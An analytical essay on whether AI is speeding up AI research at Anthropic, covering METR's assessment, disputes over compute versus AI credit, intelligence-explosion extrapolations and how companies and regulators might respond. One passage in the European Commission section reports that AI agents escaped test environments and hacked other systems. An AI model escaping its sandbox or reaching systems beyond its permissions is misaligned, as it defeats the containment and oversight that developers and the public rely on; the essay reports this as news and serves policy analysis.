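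Outsiders would then have to trust the figures. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention. A company looking for investors might exaggerate it instead. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data, but that doesn't make the data public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

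### Trials

Accounting can only show that something other than spending raised output, but a randomised trial could identify the cause. The simplest trial would give some research teams the newest model and others an older one, keeping staff and compute equal. Any lasting difference in output between the two groups would be due to the model.

The trial would have to be large to detect a small gain. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop sustains itself if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research 15% more productive. If output varies between teams by about 50% of the average, a trial would need about 175 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% difference. If the trial compared two models five points apart, the same gain per point would roughly double output, and about ten teams in each group would be enough. But the company would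 have to withhold its best model from one group for months, which would be hard to accept while competing with other companies.

A second kind of trial would give some teams twice as many researchers, some twice as much compute and some both. If doubling either one raises output by about 40%, and doubling both doubles it, then each can partly make up for a shortage of the other. If doubling either one adds only 10%, research needs both together, and large numbers of AI researchers would soon run out of chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper versions. A company could use AI agents in place of the extra researchers, or it could ask its managers how much more progress they would make in each case. The managers' answers would share some of the weaknesses of staff estimates of uplift, though managers do make decisions of this kind when they divide up budgets.

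Chan and colleagues propose testing people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same research tasks. The results of such tests depend heavily on which tasks are chosen. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model judged that Mythos Preview had made the better choice 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice had been good, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. Neither figure measures how often AI would make the better choice on an ordinary day.

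### Why better data may not end the argument

Helen Toner and colleagues reported in 2026 on an expert workshop on automating AI research, held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They found that new data might not settle the dispute, because each side would interpret the data using its own model of how AI research works.

Chan and colleagues show that a single task that only people can do may hold back everything else, and that automating it could greatly speed up progress while hardly changing the measures of automation. So if AI did 95% of the research tasks at a company and progress had not sped up, the evidence would fit two opposing views. A sceptic would conclude that the remaining 5% matters most and that AI can't do it, while someone who expects an explosion would conclude that it will start as soon as AI learns to do those tasks.

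A trial that gave a team more AI agents but no more chips might still narrow the disagreement if both sides made their predictions first. People who think experiments are the bottleneck should predict little gain, while those who expect a software explosion should predict a large one.

AI researchers agree more about the next few years than about what follows. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project and finally runs whole projects. Their predictions diverged after that, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies. These proportions may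 not hold for the whole field, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations.

Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of speeding up AI research, half thought companies would keep them for themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason for keeping them was that a release would help competitors. Others mentioned the shortage of chips, and one thought $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Ten participants, however, said companies would need the revenue from a release. If companies do keep their best models, revenue and the time horizons of released models will lag behind internal progress, and outsiders will depend even more on what the companies choose to disclose.

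## How much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI and how much from computing power

Outsiders have studied these questions in detail inside an AI company only once. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its assessment on 5 November.

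METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no money, and it kept control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline requests for data and redact anything that wasn't already public. It told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress, which are where anyone trying to separate self-improvement from investment would want to start. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, though, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

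### How much faster

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the result, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is uncertain how this relates to broader real-world ability. AP (2026) reported more simply that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

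The public part of the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

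Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

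Those assumptions matter so much partly because Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many benchmarks. On the usual S-shaped curve, going from 98% to 99% counts as the same capability gain as going from 50% to 67%, since both halve the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. A few badly written questions could therefore shift the estimate for the newest models quite a lot.

METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison among its own models more trustworthy. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, so part of the increase could be a return to its normal pace.

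Most of the baseline, however, falls after April 2024, when progress at the frontier had already sped up by 90%, according to Epoch AI. METR is therefore comparing the past year with a period that was fast by earlier standards, so its result isn't just a second count of the gains from the arrival of reasoning models.

### Why unreleased models changed the picture

Based on the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this argument valid before the assessment but untenable after it. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

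The later models change the estimate only slightly, but they also help distinguish a lasting speed-up from a one-time jump. Suppose a company's models normally gain ten index points a year. If the pace doubles, they gain ten points in the first six months and 20 in the first year. If the pace stays the same but one model brings a one-time bonus of five points, they also gain ten points in the first six months, but only 15 in the first year. The two cases look the same at six months. Anthropic's unreleased models serve as the later data, and they made a lasting change in the trend look more likely.

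METR put released and unreleased models on the same timeline by dating each one from when it became available to most Anthropic employees. That date matters for self-improvement because a model can then start helping with research, even if it is never released. For the unreleased models, METR worked from records of their scores and neither asked for nor received access to the models.

The public and internal versions of Anthropic's estimate also differed. In its public report in August, Anthropic described AI's effect on the pace of its research as substantial but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speed-up, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and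 thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### METR's case for AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It had internal data on training compute that outsiders lack, but a rough calculation also makes the conclusion plausible. Steady growth in training compute, however rapid, was already part of the old trend, so compute could change the trend only by growing faster than before. Suppose training compute normally accounts for a third of progress and had been growing fourfold a year. For training compute alone to raise overall progress to 1.9 times the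 old pace, it would have had to grow about 170-fold in a year.

That leaves better algorithms and data, which people or AI could have produced. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. The 80% figure doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research. METR found that AI working fully autonomously could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

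METR thinks factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025. That fits what Anthropic was saying. In February 2026 Dario Amodei guessed that coding models were speeding up the company's work by 15–20% overall, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. That speed-up is too small to explain most of a doubling. Anthropic also attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. So if METR is right, AI became the main cause of an acceleration that people had started.

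The reasons behind the 80% are mostly in the redacted material, so outsiders have to rely on what employees said. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. In informal polls on Slack, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

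These accounts support the idea that AI removed a bottleneck in coding. But running far more experiments takes far more research compute, so research compute could still explain some of the speed-up even if training compute is ruled out.

### Tadepalli's reply

On 28 November, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR had attributed the effects of that extra compute to AI. Researchers think of ideas and write code to test them, and chips run the tests, so neither researchers nor chips are much use without the other.

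Tadepalli represents this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

pace of research = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Labour here includes work by people and AI. The exponents add to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Greenblatt devised the formula to work out how much a given uplift would speed up progress if compute stayed on its old path. He assumes that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and training compute for the rest. For overall progress to double while training compute grows as before, research on algorithms has to go 2.5 times as fast, which he estimates would require a roughly fivefold uplift.

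Tadepalli objects that compute wouldn't stay on its old path. Suppose AI makes Anthropic's researchers twice as productive. They now have twice as many experiments ready to run, and an additional chip is worth 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as much as before. If chips still cost the same, Anthropic should keep adding them until one more is again worth only its price. In this formula, that happens when research compute has also doubled.

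The pace of research then doubles. Better AI multiplies it by 1.46, and the extra compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37. On a logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add, AI accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. METR attributed about 20% of the acceleration to other causes. Dividing the remaining 80% in the same proportions gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives the same figures.

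Some of METR's interviews support Tadepalli. One researcher said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another said that they were now limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code. METR expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the next 12 months. Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can get more.

But he is inferring what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do. Its research compute was presumably growing quickly before October 2025 too, and only growth beyond that trend could have contributed to the acceleration. A single snapshot, like the one Anthropic published in September, can't show whether the growth sped up. METR had planned to check a slightly different question, how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through.

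### How well the 44% holds up

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, but also 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute. The table keeps METR's 20% for other causes and Tadepalli's assumption that compute grows in step with uplift.

| Exponent on labour | AI's share of the acceleration | Research compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24% | 56% |
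| 0.55 | 44% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 72% | 8% |

AI's share of the speed-up comes close to METR's 80% only if the exponent on labour is extreme. If companies spend their money well, their budgets can be used to roughly check the exponents. Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests that the exponent on labour is below 0.55 and that AI's share is even smaller.

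The price of compute is a more serious weakness in the argument, as Tadepalli acknowledges. Anthropic can buy more chips, which are scarce, or divert them from training and serving customers, and each additional chip probably costs more than the last. If the cost of an additional chip rises 1.5-fold with every doubling of research compute, a company whose researchers become twice as productive adds only about 40% to its research compute, and AI's share of the acceleration rises from 44% to 57%.

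His claim that AI's share is below half therefore depends on chips being available at almost constant cost. With the same exponents, a cost increase of 15% per doubling would raise AI's share to half. To get close to METR's figure, the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling. AI would then account for 80% of the joint effect of AI and compute, but only 64% of the whole acceleration, because METR left 20% to other causes.

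AI's share of the speed-up also depends on how far ideas can replace experiments. If researchers can use AI to predict which experiments will fail, they don't need to pay ever higher prices for chips, and more of the speed-up comes from AI. The interviews suggest, however, that ideas and chips are useful mainly in combination. In that case, Tadepalli calculates, AI's share of the joint effect stays below 75% even if the cost of additional chips rises fourfold with each doubling.

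Anthropic might also have been slow to respond. If chip prices were constant, AI could account for 80% of the joint effect only if the company had made less than a third of the worthwhile increase in research compute after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if AI companies weren't constantly reconsidering how to divide their compute. OpenAI's records support his view, showing that in August it moved a large part of its research chips from one model to others within a week.

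These tests suggest that if Anthropic did expand its research compute faster than before, that expansion caused a substantial part of the speed-up. They don't establish 44% as the best estimate, because reasonable-looking inputs can give anything from a quarter to two thirds.

### What would have happened without AI

Better evidence on prices and budgets would narrow that range, but part of the disagreement isn't about evidence. In the earlier simple case, for example, AI makes researchers twice as productive and the company responds by doubling its research compute.

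| | Old research compute | Twice the research compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the AI uplift** | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| **With the AI uplift** | 1.46 | 2.00 |

AI accounts for 46%, 63% or 100% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace of research, depending on the comparison. With the AI but no extra chips, the pace would have risen from 1 to 1.46, which is 46% of the actual increase. With the extra chips but no AI, it would have reached 1.37 instead of 2, so losing the AI would have removed 63% of the increase. But without the AI uplift, Anthropic would also have had no reason to buy the extra chips. The pace would then not have risen at all, which makes AI responsible for 100% of the increase.

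All three answers are correct, each for a different hypothetical version of Anthropic, and Tadepalli's 55% is a compromise between the first two. He suggests that METR may have had the third in mind, and attributed the effects of extra research compute to AI because the company wanted that compute only once AI could use it. If so, METR and Tadepalli could agree on every fact about Anthropic and still report 80% and 44%.

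The useful comparison depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether AI has changed the course of research should compare what happened with what would have happened without AI, and should count the chips that AI led the company to buy. For whether the acceleration would continue if the supply of new chips were frozen, the relevant number is 1.46, which means more than half of the speed-up would disappear. Tadepalli therefore thinks his result strengthens the case for regulations that limit research compute. The test for self-sustaining acceleration also holds compute fixed, so METR's 80% doesn't measure how strong the core loop is.

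AI labour and computing power are also hard to separate because an AI researcher is a model running on chips. If Anthropic runs twice as many copies of the same model, it gets more research labour by spending more on compute. Only an improvement in what each copy achieves is clearly due to better AI, and part of that improvement came from earlier experiments that also ran on chips.

### Cotra's extrapolation

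Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The day after the assessment was published, she called it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

She works backwards from the doubling in overall progress. Algorithms are only one source of that progress, so they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for doubt about the speed-up and about AI's part in it. Better algorithms depend on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the uplift to labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or about 4- to 9-fold. Faster researchers also use up the easy discoveries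 sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more uplift over time. She arrives at a labour uplift of roughly tenfold today, and notes that staff reported about 12-fold.

Cotra uses "tenfold" to mean that it is as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passed. This is a bigger gain than making the team ten times larger, because people in a large team duplicate work and wait for one another. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up through hiring, however many people it added. If she is right about the uplift, ordinary spending on staff does not explain it well.

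However, the squaring assumes that research compute followed its earlier trend. If Anthropic expanded its compute in step with the uplift, as Tadepalli supposes, an uplift of only 2- to 3-fold is enough to make algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast, and that no longer agrees with the staff polls. Those polls are so imprecise that the agreement was never strong evidence for a tenfold uplift.

Cotra also expects progress to compound, which is a separate assumption. Better AI would speed up researchers more and more, which would produce better AI sooner. How quickly this accelerates depends on how much progress it takes to double the pace again. The table shows the possibilities, starting from twice the old pace.

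| Progress needed for each further doubling of the pace, in years at the old rate | Time the next three doublings take |
|---|---|
| 1 each time | 6, 3 and 1.5 months |
| 2 each time | 12, 6 and 3 months |
| 2, then twice as much each time | 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 2, then three times as much each time | 12, 18 and 27 months |

Only the first row resembles an explosion within a year. The second reaches one in about two years. In the third, progress keeps accelerating but never becomes an explosion. In the last, each doubling takes longer than the one before. METR's data cover at most one doubling, so they can't show which row applies.

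Tadepalli's point also affects the extrapolation. If each doubling of research speed needs a doubling of research compute beyond the old trend, Anthropic would have to find the extra chips within months, then within weeks. It could do that once or twice by taking chips away from customers. After that, it would depend on how fast factories and power stations can be built, and faster research doesn't by itself speed up construction.

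There are still reasons to take the faster rows seriously. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though the details are redacted. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027, and the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. People who follow the subject closely had also underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year.

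### The share sale

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published. In its S-1, the document American companies file before such a sale, it had said it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Investors might well pay more for a company whose product improves itself, so it's reasonable to ask whether Anthropic wanted METR to find an acceleration.

Anthropic could have influenced the result, because it chose which requests for data to grant and which evidence readers would see. METR admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

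Anthropic's behaviour in August doesn't fit a plan to exaggerate, though. It told the public that the speed-up was below twofold, while its private version expressed less certainty about this, and METR complained that the public statement undersold the acceleration. The redactions are harder to interpret. Publishing the most striking evidence could have helped Anthropic impress investors, but it could also have revealed any real discoveries to competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and defended them on commercial grounds. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

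The share sale gives more reason to doubt the 80% figure than the 1.9 figure. Benchmark scores are fairly hard to fake for long, because outsiders can rerun the tests on any model that Anthropic later releases. The division of credit between AI and computing power relies much more on what employees believe and on evidence that outsiders can't see. It also matters more to investors, since a speed-up that comes from AI is cheaper to continue than one that needs ever more chips. To test the division, outsiders would need monthly figures for Anthropic's research compute before and after October 2025. Those totals would probably reveal much less to competitors than the research details the company redacted.

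## How institutions recognise and respond to slow and fast takeoffs

METR and Tadepalli still disagree about how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, but Anthropic had to decide how to respond before anyone settled the question. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets the rules for that decision.

### Anthropic's threshold

Under the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic's models can cross the threshold for automated AI research in two ways. They could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or they could bring about "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

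1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the best pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It is plausible that automated research caused a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, compute or general productivity, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

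In Anthropic's example of the first condition, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together is worth a ninefold increase in compute. At twice that pace, one year would bring two normal years of progress, or an 81-fold increase. If compute still only triples, efficiency has to rise 27-fold. But a company could also reach 81-fold by using 27 times as much compute while efficiency triples. It would then meet the first condition through spending alone, which is why the second condition is necessary.

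Anthropic's earlier wording could have meant that researchers got twice as much done. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress in AI itself, which is a much higher bar.

The second condition only has to be plausible, so Anthropic can act without knowing whether AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration (METR's figure) or 44% (Tadepalli's). Either share could reasonably count as substantial.

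The rule works less well for a slow takeoff. If Naam is right that companies may need better AI just to keep progress at its current pace, that pace might never double. Anthropic would then cross its threshold only when AI could replace the entire research staff.

### How Anthropic came to declare it met

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Part of its evidence was a staff survey in which, according to METR, it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence from elsewhere, but would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

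In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, partly because its models had outgrown its best tests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for cybersecurity readers. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company saw signs of acceleration and was not slowing development broadly. METR later found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

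Anthropic's public position then changed quickly. The table includes an estimate from the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, as Mowshowitz describes it.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's public position | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| August | AI speeds up progress, but by less than a factor of two | Risk report |
| Late September | The speed-up is at least 1.5-fold | Report on Opus 5.5 |
| Early November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold | S-1 filing for its share sale |
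| 10 November | It has met the threshold | Amended S-1 |

METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up came out between the last two dates. Cotra read it alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In the amended filing, Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It could therefore declare the threshold met without agreeing with METR about the summer's models.

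Acting on forecasts makes sense if progress is about to speed up, because waiting for proof would use up the time available to prepare. But outsiders can't see the forecasts, so decisions based on them are harder to check.

### What crossing the threshold requires

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems. It also plans to test its models' behaviour systematically, improve its attempts to break its own safeguards, and pursue "moonshot" research on security. By October, Anthropic had built a prototype of how its main systems would work under extreme security measures, and considered its first goal broadly achieved.

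Anthropic recommends more for the industry, saying that every developer at this level should be able to make a strong argument that even its own chief executive couldn't misuse the models to cause a catastrophe, and that nobody had trained dangerous goals into them. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these standards alone. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to reducing risk whatever its competitors did, but it dropped that approach because if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace.

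The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision on each risk report. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers models past the threshold and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. It is unclear whether this applies when the company has met the threshold because of models it hasn't built yet. The answer should come with the next report, which is due by mid-February 2027.

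OpenAI set a higher bar with a stricter consequence. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. At that level, OpenAI would halt development until it had worked out the safeguards it needed.

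If the pace of progress rose by 50% a year, it would double after about 1.7 years and reach five times its original level after four, so Anthropic's rule would give more than two years' extra warning. If the pace doubled every six months, the extra warning would be only about eight months. Requiring several months of sustained progress would use up more of the time left in a fast takeoff.

### The six-week delay

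Anthropic has gone beyond its policy. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is probably small because the delay affects one training run at one company. Researchers can keep improving the methods they will use in January, and competitors can continue as before. If the estimate is roughly right, it supports Anthropic's reason for giving up unilateral commitments. The delay may still be worthwhile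 if the company uses it to make the next model safer.

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. The company couldn't use its newest model for this research about 15% of the time if a new one arrived every three months, and almost half the time if one arrived every month. The wait might therefore slow the core loop more in a fast takeoff, though the company could skip it whenever a competitor got ahead.

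In June, Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The difficulty is getting competitors to slow down too, which requires a measure they all accept.

### OpenAI's yardstick

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an agreement of this kind on the same day as Amodei's announcement. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

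Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model gives a probability to every word that could come next, and a perplexity of 10 means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity remains useful after models get every question on a benchmark right, when the benchmark score no longer is.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could, for example, make a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text without making it worse at research.

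Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at mathematics or coding without making it better at predicting text. Such a limit could therefore have missed much of the acceleration that came with reasoning models in 2024.

Perplexity can't show whether a model improved because of self-improvement or spending, but the proposed limits don't require that distinction because they depend on how capable AI has become, not how fast or why it improved. A slow takeoff could also reach such a limit without ever doubling the pace of progress.

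### Central banks and statistical offices

The Bank of England treats AI mainly as a risk to lenders and investors. In late November it warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to the Reuters article *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

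Financial monitoring shows who owes money to whom. Two data centres with the same cost and the same loans look identical to a financial regulator, even if one runs customer-service chatbots and the other runs AI systems that do research. The Bank can make lenders hold more capital or test whether they would survive a crash, but it wouldn't learn from either what the chips are doing.

The Bank is worried that AI won't earn the profits that share prices depend on. A successful takeoff might ease this particular worry, because if self-improvement made AI companies enormously profitable, they could easily repay their debts.

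To set interest rates, central banks need to know how fast the economy can grow without causing inflation. In 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, argued against raising rates because he suspected that official figures understated productivity growth. Profits were rising although prices were not, which was hard to explain if workers weren't producing more. Later revisions to the figures supported him. A central bank could notice faster growth this way before statisticians did, but it wouldn't learn whether AI was improving itself.

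Statistical offices also mostly see spending, but unlike central banks and outside researchers, they can require companies to answer their questions. American companies must by law answer the government's annual survey of business research, and their answers are confidential. The survey already covers spending on research staff. If it also covered how much of the remaining budget went to computing for experiments and how much to running AI researchers, statisticians would have the split that Cunningham and colleagues couldn't find. They could publish an industry average, provided there were enough large companies that nobody could work out any one company's figures from it.

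Even then, the survey would cover the inputs to research but not its results. It is also slow, because each edition covers a whole year and its findings come out later still.

### Securities regulators

A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors the main risks, and they can sue if it misleads them. This may explain why news of the threshold appeared in a securities filing months before the next risk report was due. A lawyer checking an S-1 has a strong reason to ask whether a sentence about imminent acceleration is still accurate.

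The US Securities and Exchange Commission can demand clearer disclosure and punish false statements. But it has no definition of self-improvement of its own, and companies that haven't set a threshold for it have nothing comparable to report. The commission also protects investors, whose interests may differ from everyone else's because a dangerous acceleration could be very profitable.

A listed company's quarterly accounts show how much it spends on research and investment. American companies must also report some events, such as a change of auditor, within four business days, but the rules don't specifically list a sudden acceleration in AI research. A company might still have to disclose one if it mattered to investors, though its own lawyers would make the first judgement.

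### The European Commission

The European Commission has more direct powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This test depends on compute, which is a form of investment, and would apply equally whether people or AI built the model. The Commission could still ask for documents about how a company develops its models, which might reveal much more about AI's role in the work.

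So far, visible accidents have attracted the Commission's attention. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

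The same problem could arise with self-improvement, since the company uses the AI internally and may never sell it. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, point out that the Act may not cover internal use outside the EU. The most advanced American companies could then use AI to do their research in the United States, and the Commission would mainly see the models they later offered to Europeans.

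### Auditors under the White House accord

Auditors could get closer to the research. In September 2026, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Reuters reported in December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards are set.

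An audit of internal controls would normally establish whether a company followed its own procedures. It could confirm that someone had approved each use of a new model without measuring whether that model had doubled the pace of research. METR took eleven weeks to measure this at a single company.

If the standards required companies to show auditors their research output, staff and compute every month, they would be the best existing instrument for separating self-improvement from spending. Nvidia is also in a special position because it knows how many chips it sells to everyone else. But even an excellent auditor can only report what it finds, so under a voluntary accord someone else would have to be ready to act on the report.

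### A fast takeoff

A fast takeoff would produce a much larger change in the data, but institutions would have little time to respond. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose contributors include Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, estimates that progress could be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This assumes that AI does all AI research, the return to research stays at recent estimates and no other bottleneck appears. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

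The table shows how much would happen between one set of information and the next.

| Source of information | How often it appears | Progress in between, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| GDP figures and company accounts | Every 3 months | 2.5 |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Every 3–6 months | 2.5–5 |
| Bank of England's stability reports | Every 6 months | 5 |
| American survey of business research | Every year | 10 |

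A public body that learned about the acceleration from any of these would be responding to AI several generations out of date. Even a large change may not be visible outside the company. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe thought AI research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate in the outside world.

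Governments can act quickly when they already have the means. In September 2022, the Bank of England began buying government bonds five days after a British budget caused a crisis in the bond market. It had bought bonds many times before and didn't need a new law. No government has comparable experience of slowing down AI research. If parliament first had to decide who was in charge, a response could easily take a year.

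### Two readings of a slow takeoff

A slow takeoff leaves time for new laws and better statistics, but there may never be a moment when anyone feels obliged to introduce them. Each year's change would look much like the last, and officials would keep revising their idea of what is normal. People disagree about whether this is worrying.

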